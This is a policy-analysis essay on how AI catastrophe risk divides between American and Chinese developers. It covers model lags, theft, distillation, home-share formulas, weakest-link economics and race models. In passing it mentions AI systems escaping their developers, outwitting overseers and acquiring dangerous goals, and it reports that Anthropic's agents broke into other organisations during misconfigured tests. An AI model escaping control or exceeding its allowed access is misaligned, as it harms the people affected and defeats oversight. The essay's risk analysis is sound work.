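Epoch AI made a slightly different comparison for January to May 2026, measuring how far the best open-weight models lagged behind the best closed ones. This is nearly a measure of China's lag, because the highest-scoring open-weight models in those months were Chinese. For each day, Epoch found the most recent date on which the top-scoring model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months.

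The four-month lag comes from a generous test, "not clearly better". Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled data to allow for measurement error, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it won at least 5% of those comparisons. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which takes about seven months to close at 14 points a year.

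Epoch gives two reasons to think the true lag is longer. First, open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. Second, American companies don't always release their best models. Scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to the model Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it. This delay matters for home risk because a system can escape from its developer before outsiders know it exists.

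Government testers at CAISI got a similar result, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used nine tests in five fields, including two whose questions it believes developers had not seen, so the result depends less on developers tuning their models to public tests. CAISI later judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released but still behind the American frontier.

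The gap has narrowed on cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, finds that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. This result is more relevant to catastrophe than a general index because it measures a dangerous ability directly. But it covers only one such ability, and a model could be much further behind at others, such as biology.

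In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 made many people think that China had closed the gap with the United States. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the evaluator Arena ranked K3 above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

Axios' headline was exaggerated. Moonshot published results on 35 tests, but scaling01 points out that none covered cyberattacks, biology or chemistry and that 24 measured vision or work as an agent. On difficult mathematics, K3 still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Using preliminary results from Epoch, scaling01 scored K3 at about 155.5 and Fable 5 at 160, and put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. K3's weak results in the joint British and American cyber tests also suggest that it is behind, though The Decoder's *Kimi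 K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did better than GLM-5.2. CAISI cautions that its overall estimate of K3's cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it comes from a single set of 41 tasks.

These lags all measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A government worried about a particular dangerous ability needs to know how long Chinese developers will take to reach a level that American developers have just reached, which may be longer. Scaling01 extended the trends and estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a plausible range of about nine to 14 months. If Moonshot or Z.ai keeps up its own faster pace, the gap would be nearer nine months. This forecast comes from one commentator and relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview,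 so it deserves less weight than the measured lags.

Scaling01 also expected the situation to change once OpenAI and Anthropic released the stronger models they had presumably finished training. GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 came out in September, so the July estimates don't cover them.

### How a trained model spreads

A country's share of the chips matters less once a model exists, because copying a model takes far less computing power than training one. Copies can spread through theft, distillation and open release.

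Theft removes the lag. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fit on a few hard disks. Someone who stole the weights of a similar American model would have its full capability at once. They would still need many chips to serve millions of users or to run thousands of copies on one problem, but a single group trying to make a pathogen wouldn't need thousands of copies.

Distillation is slower and imperfect. A developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, and scaling01 also counts it as distillation when the stronger model grades the weaker one's answers. On one popular index, the leading Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, although they have fewer chips. Scaling01 offers distillation as one explanation, but says that catching up may be easier than leading and that companies may be training for the tests in the index.

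The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 is so much weaker at cyberattacks than at ordinary work. This would make sense if American models refuse most hacking requests, because a developer can't copy answers it never gets. General tests may then understate how far distilled models trail American ones in the abilities that could cause a catastrophe.

A model spreads furthest when its weights are openly released. Moonshot announced that it would publish K3's weights less than two weeks after launch. The Decoder notes that open-weight models are also much cheaper to run than closed ones.

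If a criminal in Ohio uses a downloaded Chinese model to attack American hospitals, the harm counts as rival risk for the United States, because the Chinese developer could have prevented it by not publishing the model. If a criminal in Chengdu uses the same model to attack Chinese hospitals, the harm counts as home risk for China. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so Chinese developers probably account for a larger share of the risk from misuse than China's share of the chips would suggest.

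### A rough estimate

A simple formula turns these figures into a home share. The results are illustrative, not published estimates, and some of the inputs are guesses.

Let w be the home country's part of the world's most capable AI development, and let r be how many times more dangerous the rival's development is per unit of capability. Home developers contribute danger in proportion to w. The rival does the remaining part, 1 − w, and each unit of it is r times as dangerous, so the rival contributes (1 − w) × r. The home share is the home contribution divided by the total:

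home share = w / (w + (1 − w)r)

If American developers do 80% of development (w = 0.8) and Chinese developers are twice as dangerous (r = 2), the American contribution is 0.8 and the Chinese contribution is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The home share for the United States is then 0.8 out of 1.2, or 67%. The next table shows the home share for other values of r, and for a larger and a smaller American share of development. The last column shows China's home share when it does the other 20%.

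| How dangerous Chinese developers are compared with American ones (r) | US home share, w = 0.7 | US home share, w = 0.8 | US home share, w = 0.9 | China's home share, w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally (1) | 70% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Twice (2) | 54% | 67% | 82% | 33% |
| Four times (4) | 37% | 50% | 69% | 50% |
| Ten times (10) | 19% | 29% | 47% | 71% |

The American home share falls to one-half when r = w / (1 − w). For that to happen, Chinese developers would have to be 2.3 times as dangerous as American ones at w = 0.7, four times at w = 0.8, and nine times at w = 0.9.

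The evidence on how careful each side is suggests that Chinese models are easier to misuse and that models from both countries are about equally likely to misbehave. It doesn't give a value for r, but it fits an r between 1 and 4 better than an r of 10. With w at 0.8, the American home share would then be between 50% and 80%. An estimate of about two-thirds is reasonable, but it could easily be wrong by 15 points in either direction.

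By contrast, most of the AI risk to Chinese citizens comes from American companies, unless Chinese developers are more than four times as dangerous as American ones. If developers in the two countries are equally careful, four-fifths of the risk comes from the American companies, which Beijing can't regulate.

A lower home share doesn't necessarily mean less risk. Suppose the risk from American developers is 2% and the risk from a rival's is 0.5%, which gives a home share of 80% (the overlap is small enough to ignore). If the rival buys more chips and doubles its AI development, its risk might rise to 1%. The home share would then fall to 67%, but the risk from American developers would still be 2% and the total would have risen from 2.5% to 3%.

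### Countries with few developers

For most countries, w is close to zero. Dror Poleg charted Epoch's data on notable AI models and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. Brazil or Kenya therefore has a home share of about 0%, regardless of how careful we think American and Chinese developers are.

If the French developer Mistral did 1% of the world's most capable development and its work were as dangerous as the average foreign developer's, France's home share would be 1%. If Mistral's work were five times as dangerous, the share would be about 5%. The European Union's home share would also be about 5% if it has 5% of the world's computing power in 2031 and uses it as the rest of the world does.

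Britain is harder to classify, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Epoch's table from the end of 2025 labels Google DeepMind's models both American and British, while its table from May 2026 labels them only American. The five American-owned developers and the whole of China had 8.1 million H100-equivalents between them, and Google DeepMind was using about 1.6 million of these. If all of Google DeepMind counted as British, Britain's share of development would be almost 20%, about the same as China's. That is too high, since Google makes the largest decisions and most of the company's chips are outside Britain. But 0% would be too low, because British law applies to the people in London who build the models.

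### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that danger grows in proportion to the amount of AI development. That is a good assumption for accidents that could happen in any training run or to any agent, but a bad one for other dangers.

Some harms need only a fixed level of capability. A model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen is no less dangerous because another country has a better one. A developer seven months behind reaches that level seven months later, and its models can then cause the same harm, even if it has a quarter as many chips.

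Suppose that American models reach the dangerous level today and Chinese models reach it in seven months, and that each country then adds the same small chance of a catastrophe every month. Over five years, American developers add risk for 60 months and Chinese developers for 53. The American home share is 60 out of 113, or 53%, far below the 80% that the formula gives when r is 1. If Chinese developers add twice as much risk per month as American developers, the American share falls to 36%.

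The home share also depends on the length of the period counted. Over the first year alone, American developers add risk for 12 months and Chinese developers for only five, so the American home share is 71%. It would be 92% if Chinese models took 11 months to catch up, as scaling01 forecast for Mythos Preview. Someone who expects the dangerous period to be short, perhaps because governments will soon impose controls, should therefore attribute more of the risk to the leader.

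Other harms may require the most capable AI system in the world. A system that escapes its developers might have to defeat defenders who have the best AI systems. If only the leading system could do that, only the leading country could cause this kind of catastrophe. As long as the United States is ahead, its home share of this risk would then be 100%, however careless Chinese developers are.

| How dangerous Chinese developers are (r) | Danger grows with the amount of development (w = 0.8) | Danger needs a fixed level (five years, seven-month lag) | Danger needs the best system |
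|---|---|---|---|
| Equally (1) | 80% | 53% | 100% |
| Twice (2) | 67% | 36% | 100% |
| Four times (4) | 50% | 22% | 100% |
| Ten times (10) | 29% | 10% | 100% |

All the percentages are American home shares. They vary at least as much across columns as across rows, so how people expect a catastrophe to happen matters about as much as what they think of Chinese developers.

Misuse belongs mostly in the column for a fixed level. Loss of control is harder to place. If a system only has to outwit its own developers, loss of control also needs a fixed level, because people don't get smarter when better AI exists elsewhere. If the developers and the authorities will be using even better AI to watch for trouble, the leader should be the main danger. Good monitoring seems likely to help, but DeepSeek or Moonshot would have to use it, and they may have no access to the best American systems.

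The calculation for a fixed level also leaves out what people do during the lag. When an American model first becomes able to find a certain kind of software flaw, companies have several months to fix those flaws before open-weight models can find them. This makes the months after China catches up less dangerous than the calculation assumes. But the time to prepare is getting shorter. In June 2026 Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, 2026).

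### Which country people blame

The best-known estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, including Toby Ord's, cover the whole world without dividing the risk by country. People who study the United States and China mostly argue about the two countries' aims or behaviour and don't estimate probabilities.

In the New York Times podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, says American companies are betting enormous sums on artificial general intelligence and on something more capable after that. By artificial general intelligence he means AI that can do virtually anything a person can do on a computer. He says Chinese companies care more about making models cheap, getting many people to use them and building practical things such as robots. Chan doesn't estimate either country's share of the risk.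 But if he is right, and a catastrophe would most likely come from a system far more capable than people, the United States is the larger source of risk because its companies are trying harder to build one.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because Chan also says that Chinese companies want to keep pace with American ones, and he puts them three to nine months behind. A company that builds a dangerous system nine months after its competitor still creates a risk, whatever it wanted the system for. Chinese companies' aims would reduce the risk only if they led those companies to stop following at some point, and the measured lags don't suggest that they have stopped so far. A chip shortage could slow them down, but that is unrelated to their aims.

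Alex Mallen points out that Chinese agents show the same warning signs as American ones but are less capable. This is a better reason to attribute more of the current risk to the American side, because it doesn't depend on any claim about what anyone wants.

People who worry more about China usually point to evidence that its developers are less careful, such as the DeepSeek test results that Howard Lutnick cited. Scaling01 believes that American companies do much more thorough safety testing, and estimates that this could add a month to the true gap. Others point out that China has far fewer researchers and organisations working on the dangers of very advanced AI.

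These are good reasons to think that r is above 1, but they don't show that China is the larger source. At w = 0.8, Chinese developers would have to be more than four times as dangerous for that to be true, and a difference in the number of safety researchers is not enough evidence of so large a gap. The case is much stronger for harms that need a fixed level of capability. For those harms, China becomes the larger source over five years if its developers are only 13% more dangerous than American ones, since 60 divided by 53 is 1.13. Somebody who worries mainly about engineered pathogens and thinks open release makes Chinese models easier to misuse can reasonably conclude that most of the risk to Americans comes from China.

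Sihao Huang, then a technology policy fellow at RAND, put more weight on the competition between the two countries. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither rushed. He thought the worst consequence of a race was reckless development.

If Huang is right, neither w nor r is fixed. Part of the danger from American developers exists because they fear Chinese ones, and part of the danger from Chinese developers exists because they are trying to catch up. The formula assigns each part to the country whose developers built the system. This is correct under the prevention rule, but it may understate how much a change on one side could affect the other.

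Huang doubted, however, that fear of China drove the people who build American models. He guessed that an average DeepMind engineer wasn't thinking about Baidu or Alibaba every day, and that the main competition was with Anthropic and OpenAI. He then put China a year and a half to two years behind on general-purpose models. The gap is now less than a year, which makes Chinese developers harder to ignore. But if American companies would race one another anyway, most of the risk from their haste would remain even if China stopped building advanced AI.

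## If a rival is reckless, how much of the benefit of safety at home is left?

Safety spending at home is completely wasted only if the rival would have caused a catastrophe in every case where that spending prevents one, which need not be true even of a reckless rival. If the best-known estimates of AI risk are roughly right, a reckless rival removes only a few per cent of the benefit, unless its systems tend to fail in the same circumstances as the home country's.

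Some argue that Washington wastes its money by paying to make American AI systems safer while Chinese developers remain careless. If a Chinese system then kills most people on earth, Americans included, the money will have saved nobody.

Spending on safety at home saves no one if a Chinese catastrophe would have happened anyway. But in other cases an American system would have killed the same people and no Chinese system would have, so the spending saves everyone. Let c be the chance that the rival would have caused a catastrophe in a case where extra care at home averts one. Cutting home risk by Δ percentage points then lowers the total risk by Δ(1 − c), so the spending has its full effect if c is zero and no effect if c is 100%.

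### When failures are independent

If failures are independent, c is just the rival risk, b, and the cut is worth Δ(1 − b).

In the earlier example, the home risk is 10% and the rival risk is 20%. If better safety work halves the home risk to 5%, the total risk, a + b − ab, falls from 28% to 24%, so a 5-point cut at home lowers the total by 4 points. If the rival had a 50% chance of killing a large part of humanity, the same cut would lower the total from 55% to 52.5%, so half of the benefit would remain.

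*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2002) derives the same formula for airlines that pass luggage to each other. Suppose an airline that doesn't screen bags has a chance p of loading a bomb onto its own plane, and a chance q of receiving one from a careless partner. An explosion costs L. Without screening, the airline's expected loss is pL + (1 − p)qL, because the partner's bomb matters only if the plane hasn't already blown up. With screening, the expected loss is qL. The difference is p(1 − q)L, so the partner's carelessness reduces the value of screening by the fraction q. In a real case described in Wharton Magazine's *At Risk*, the bomb that destroyed a Pan Am flight over Scotland in 1988 came from a connecting airline with loose security.

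The formula depends on the loss happening only once. For ordinary losses, a second risk can have the opposite effect. *Optimal Prevention for Multiple Risks* (Courbage, Loubergé and Peter, 2017) finds that people spend more on reducing one risk when they also face another that they can't reduce. A likely reason is that ordinary losses add up. A farmer who might lose his crop can less easily afford to lose his barn as well. But a person can die only once, so a second deadly risk makes it less valuable to guard against the first.

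The value of protecting yourself falls further as the number of careless partners grows. In one of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, a bomb causes a loss of 1,000 and an airline has a 10% chance of loading one itself, so screening would be worth 100 if the airline operated alone. With two careless partners, it would be worth 71.25. In a large computer network where a virus can spread from one machine to all the others, protecting one machine is worth almost nothing if none of the others is protected.

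*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares several powers racing each other to "global Russian roulette". If two players each fire once, with one bullet in six chambers and everybody's life at stake, the chance of disaster is 31%. If one of them refuses to play, it falls to 17%. Refusing therefore removes 14 percentage points of risk, five-sixths of the 17 points it would remove if nobody else were playing.

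A rival's recklessness also takes away less of the benefit of safety at home when the risks are smaller. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths studied how people divide a budget between several deadly risks, where the chances of surviving each one multiply. If the chances of surviving two dangers are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% makes the overall chance 3.6%, while raising the second to 80% makes it only 3.2%. Participants missed this and spread the money too evenly. But in a discussion of the study, Elga agreed that the effect is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%.

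AI risk is probably in that range. Suppose the total risk is 10%, Toby Ord's estimate for a century, and two-thirds of it comes from American developers. The risk to the United States from a rival is then about 3.4%, and American safety work keeps almost 97% of its value. Independent failures would make that work nearly worthless only if a Chinese catastrophe were nearly certain.

### When the rival fails in all the same cases

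The argument that money spent on safety at home is wasted is strongest when the rival fails whenever the home side does. This could happen if both sides face the same technical problem and nobody knows how hard it is.

Suppose the difficulty of controlling an advanced AI system lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and a developer causes a catastrophe if the difficulty is higher than its safety work can handle. Suppose also that American developers can handle a difficulty of up to 90 and Chinese developers up to 80. The risk from American developers is then 10% and the risk from Chinese developers 20%, but the total is only 20%, because any problem too hard for the Americans is also too hard for the Chinese.

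If the Americans improve their safety work until they can handle a difficulty of 95, they halve their own risk, but the total stays at 20%. The improvement prevents an American catastrophe when the difficulty is between 90 and 95, but a Chinese system causes one anyway. The total risk would fall only if the Chinese developers improved, perhaps by adopting American techniques.

The result is different if the home side has the higher risk. If the Americans can handle only 70 and the Chinese 80, the total risk is 30%. Each point the Americans improve lowers the total by one point until they reach 80, after which further improvement has no effect.

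The United States may well be in that position. If American developers account for two-thirds of a total risk of about 10%, home risk is about 6.8% and rival risk about 3.4%. American developers could then halve their risk and the country would get the full benefit, even if failures were completely nested. In that case, by contrast, safety work in China would not reduce the risk to Chinese citizens as long as American developers were the larger source of risk.

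The risks from a country's own developers can also overlap. If every American developer faces the same technical problem, the American risk depends on whichever company is least able to handle it. Making Anthropic safer would not reduce that risk while xAI remained more dangerous. But Washington can pass laws that bind xAI, so a reckless company at home is more a reason to regulate than to give up.

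### The economics of the weakest link

Economists call something a public good if everybody benefits from it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Avoiding a global catastrophe is a public good for every country. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that AI safety may be underfunded because each country pays the full cost of its own efforts but receives only part of the benefit.

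How much one country's safety effort helps depends on how all countries' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three possibilities. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with the defence of a city. With a summation good, the efforts add up, as when many builders strengthen one wall. With a weakest-link good, only the smallest effort counts, because attackers come over the lowest part of the wall. With a best-shot good, only the largest effort counts, as when a city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

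*Why cooperate?* (Barrett) applies a similar classification to global problems. Asteroid defence is a best-shot good because one country could deflect an asteroid for everybody. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, gives polio eradication as a weakest-link good, because the disease survives unless every country takes part. Protecting the ozone layer is close to a summation good, because it needs the combined effort of most countries, but a small one that stays out does little harm.

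AI safety is a weakest-link good if failures are nested, because the chance of avoiding a catastrophe then equals the more dangerous side's chance of avoiding one. If failures are independent and the risks are small, it is almost a summation good. The total risk is then close to the sum of the two sides' risks, so cutting either side's risk by one percentage point cuts the total by nearly one point. A vaccine design or a safety technique that everyone can use is a best-shot good.

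In the weakest-link case, Varian finds no point in making more effort than whoever cares least about reliability, which supports the claim that extra safety is wasted. In Hirshleifer's best-known example, each landowner on an island builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone, so any height above that level is wasted.

In a simple version of the problem, each of two players can give up 1 to contribute. Both receive 2 if both contribute, and neither receives anything otherwise. Each player therefore has a net gain of 1 if both contribute, while a player who contributes alone loses 1.

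With a weakest-link good, a player gains nothing by leaving the work to the other. With a best-shot good, such as deflecting an asteroid, a country can benefit from another's work without contributing. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. If AI failures are nested, safety is a weakest-link good, so a government that understands this has little reason to be reckless in the hope that its rival will be careful. It might still be reckless because it doesn't understand the danger or cares more about winning.

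### Which case AI resembles

AI failures are probably somewhere between nested and independent. The table shows the effect of cutting home risk from 10% to 5%, with rival risk at 20%, for different values of c.

| Chance that the rival would have caused a catastrophe in the averted cases (c) | Total risk before | Total risk after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| 20% (independent) | 28% | 24% | 4 points |
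| 60% | 24% | 22% | 2 points |
| 100% (nested) | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

Loss of control is probably the route to catastrophe where the American and Chinese risks overlap most. American and Chinese developers train their models in similar ways, and the models have shown similar faults. If a training method produces dangerous goals in systems that are capable enough, every developer who uses it faces the same danger. A Chinese developer that trained its model on an American model's answers might also copy faults that the American company hadn't noticed.

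However, similar faults wouldn't necessarily lead to the same catastrophe on both sides. A fault does harm only if developers miss it and the system gets a chance to act on it, which partly depends on luck. Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations because its staff had set up some tests wrongly. Somebody at DeepSeek could make the same kind of mistake, but correcting Anthropic's tests still prevents harm that DeepSeek might never have caused.

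The two sides may also want different things from AI. Kyle Chan says American companies are the ones betting on systems more capable than people. If he is right, and such systems are the main danger, preventing an American failure would often be enough to avoid a catastrophe, because the rival would be less likely to cause one. If only the world's most capable system could cause a catastrophe, preventing an American failure would also be enough for as long as the United States stayed ahead.

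How much one country's safeguards reduce misuse depends on what other models are available. If an American model refuses to help an attacker develop a pathogen, the refusal may prevent the attack altogether, but only until open-weight models with weak safeguards catch up. After that, it may make almost no difference.

Theft is closer to the independent case. When an American model is well ahead of anything in China, preventing its theft removes a danger that a careless Chinese developer couldn't yet create. This benefit also shrinks once Chinese models reach the same level.

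Nobody has measured c. As a guess, suppose that Chinese developers would be certain to fail in half of the cases where American ones would, and that in the other half their chance of failing is the ordinary rival risk. If the rival risk is 20%, each percentage point cut from American risk lowers total risk by 0.4 points. If it is 3.4%, each point cut lowers total risk by 0.48 points. The difference is only 0.08 points because most of the lost benefit comes from the half of cases in which Chinese developers are certain to fail too. People who think safety at home is wasted should therefore focus more on why the two sides' failures would coincide than on how careless the rival is.

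### The value of delay

Even when failures are nested, preventing a catastrophe at home still has value, because the rival's catastrophe usually comes later. If American systems reach a dangerous level first, making them safe gives everyone extra time, until Chinese systems reach that level.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The group estimates that if the leader stopped improving its systems, the rival would need about a year to catch up. That is longer than the lead because the rival may advance more slowly than the leader did.

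A delay is worth little if people don't use it. If the average citizen would otherwise live another 40 years, postponing her death by seven months gives her about 1.5% of the extra life that preventing the catastrophe would. The chance that somebody uses those months to stop the second catastrophe matters much more. If that chance is one in five, cutting home risk by 5 points lowers total risk by about 1 point, even when failures are nested.

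Safety research is one way to use the time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that is better than human scientists in every field. In this model, danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge builds up. In the main version, a year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been, and seven months reduces it to about 55%.

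Those figures illustrate how delay might work and don't estimate what it would achieve. Gan set the rate of learning to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project that a strict safety regime would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. In the model, if people learn nothing during a delay, it increases the total risk, because dangerous systems already in use add some every month. American research done during the delay would reduce the danger from Chinese systems only if Chinese developers used it.

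A careful country's lead over its rival limits how long it can wait. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms whose AI systems can become more capable than safety research can handle. In one pattern of behaviour it studies, the lagging firm always races. The leader races until its systems exceed what safety research can handle by a chosen amount, then pauses until either safety research or the other firm catches up.

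Governments could also use the months to fix vulnerable software, prepare for pandemics or negotiate inspections. A prevented catastrophe might make negotiating easier, because if an American company could show how its system would have escaped, other governments would have better evidence that the danger was real. But a few months is a short time for diplomacy, as the slow start of the American and Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents suggests.

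### Defences that work whoever built the system

In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks points out a flaw in the story of the island. A landowner whose neighbour refuses to build a proper dyke can put one around his own land. Suppose two owners each have half of a square island. An owner who protects only his coast builds a dyke as long as two sides of the square. To enclose his half, he must also build a third length across the middle of the island, which costs him 50% more but keeps him dry however low his neighbour's dyke is.

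Some spending on AI safety protects a country whether the danger comes from its own AI or a rival's. If a country can detect a new disease early and make vaccines quickly, its citizens are safer whether the attacker used an American model or a Chinese one. Fixing flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids protects them against AI agents from either country. American models that are good at breaking into computers could help by finding these flaws for defenders before attackers do.

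Making home developers more careful is worth less when a rival is more reckless, but defences that stop AI catastrophes whichever country causes them are worth more. A defence that stops one in ten of all AI catastrophes (an invented figure) removes a tenth of the total risk, and a reckless rival makes that total larger. The table compares such a defence with halving home risk from 10% to 5%.

| Situation | Total risk at the start | Gain from halving home risk | Gain from a defence that stops one catastrophe in ten |
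|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, rival risk 20% | 28% | 4 points | 2.8 points |
| Independent failures, rival risk 50% | 55% | 2.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Nested failures, rival risk 20% | 20% | 0 points | 2 points |

A government that believes its rival is reckless should therefore move some of its safety money to defence, and more if it also thinks failures are nested. But it should not conclude that all safety spending is pointless.

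Defences can also help the rival. Brooks notes that the neighbour can use the wall across the middle of the island to protect his own land more cheaply. Similarly, a vaccine developed in America could protect people in China, and repairing widely used software makes it safer in both countries. An American government that counts only its own citizens wouldn't care directly about these benefits to China, but it loses nothing from them unless the defence also gives the rival a military advantage.

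Defences work much better against some dangers than others. Vaccines and software repairs protect against attacks similar to ones people already understand. They may do little against an AI system far more capable than its opponents, because it could look for a method nobody had prepared for. They also wouldn't stop a nuclear war started by an AI system's mistake, although food reserves could reduce starvation afterwards. A defence has to exist before the danger arrives, so a government that waits for an American model to show a new dangerous ability may have only about half a year to build one.

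## Does spending on safety give the lead to the rival?

Safety work uses researchers, chips and time that domestic developers could spend on staying ahead. If the rival's developers are more dangerous, a government that makes its own companies safer but slower could increase the risk to its citizens. Whether it does depends on how much the safety work shortens the lead. The testing and disclosure rules that American states have passed so far probably shorten it by a few days. A year-long slowdown that China did not join would put China ahead.

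### When the first system decides everything

The lead matters most if one AI system is decisive, meaning that whoever builds it first can stop anyone else's system from mattering. The risk of a catastrophe then depends only on who builds it first and how careful they are. Let s be the chance that home developers are first, a the chance that their system then causes a catastrophe, and b the corresponding chance if the rival's developers are first.

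risk = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If American developers have an 80% chance of being first, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if they are first (a) and 20% if a rival is (b), the total risk is 8% + 4%, or 12%. Two-thirds of it comes from American developers, which matches the rough estimate of today's home share.

Suppose safety work halves a, the chance of catastrophe if the nation's own developers are first, from 10% to 5%. If the work takes no time, the total risk falls from 12% to 8%. If it instead delays the nation enough to cut its chance of being first from 80% to 70%, the total risk is 70% × 5% + 30% × 20%, or 9.5%, which is still lower than without the safety work.

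To find the break-even point, call the cut in home risk Δ, the new home risk a′, and the lost chance of being first σ. The safety work removes s × Δ of risk. But it also means that a rival system with risk b sometimes arrives in place of a home system with risk a′, which adds σ × (b − a′). The work therefore pays as long as

σ < sΔ / (b − a′)

In the example, the limit is 0.8 × 5 / (20 − 5), or about 27 percentage points. The United States could let its chance of being first fall from 80% to 53% before the safety work did more harm than good. If the rival is far more reckless and b is 50%, the limit is only 9 points. If b is no higher than a′, losing the race adds no risk of catastrophe, so any safety work lowers the overall risk.

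This calculation counts only catastrophes, but many people would also hate to see the rival win without one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If a rival's victory without a catastrophe is a quarter as bad as a catastrophe, then a rival victory at b = 20% is as bad as a 40% chance of catastrophe (20% + ¼ × 80%), and the limit falls from 27 points to 11.

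| Rival risk if the rival is first (b) | Only catastrophes count | Rival victory a quarter as bad as a catastrophe | Rival victory half as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 points (all of it) | 15 points | 8 points |
| 20% | 27 points | 11 points | 7 points |
| 50% | 9 points | 7 points | 6 points |

Each cell gives the most that the chance of being first can fall if safety work halves home risk from 10% to 5%.

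The fear of a rival victory matters even more when catastrophes are unlikely. If a is 1% and b is 2%, and only catastrophes count, halving a justifies giving up as much as 27 percentage points of the chance of being first. If a rival victory is itself a quarter as bad as a catastrophe, that falls to 1.5 points. A person can therefore, without contradiction, oppose almost any safety measure that causes delay if they think AI is fairly safe and dread Chinese dominance, or support most such measures if they think AI is very dangerous.

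Much of the dispute is therefore about how bad a rival victory would be, and few people defend a numerical estimate. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, when factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. If a marginal advantage wouldn't lead to domination, no system is decisive and the formula doesn't apply. Losing the lead would then matter less, because developers on both sides would keep adding to the risk whoever was ahead.

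### What the race models add

The formula treats each side's carefulness as fixed. In a real race, developers may take fewer precautions because they fear losing. Researchers have studied this effect in three formal models.

The simplest model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing one.

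Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

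When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and e is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the second team has no reason to cut that far, and the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.6.

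The size of the lead therefore limits how safe the leader can be without falling behind. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 80%. Less enmity, like a bigger lead, raises the leader's safety and lowers the risk.

The next table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. The higher μ is, the more skill matters to the result relative to cutting corners.

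| What the teams know | e = 1, μ = 1 | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the risk of disaster is lowest when no team knows its own or its rivals' capability. Such teams can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would help them win. Adding teams usually raises the risk. When teams know nothing, consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster (e = 1), and gain as much from capability as from taking risks (μ = 1), the risk rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five.

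The model's weak point is its assumption about how far safety sets a team back. Each unit of safety lowers the team's score by one unit, so at μ = 1 complete safety lowers it by as much as the gap between the best and the worst possible developer. If real precautions have a much smaller effect, the model greatly exaggerates the danger. It also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins and that the loser can't cause a disaster.

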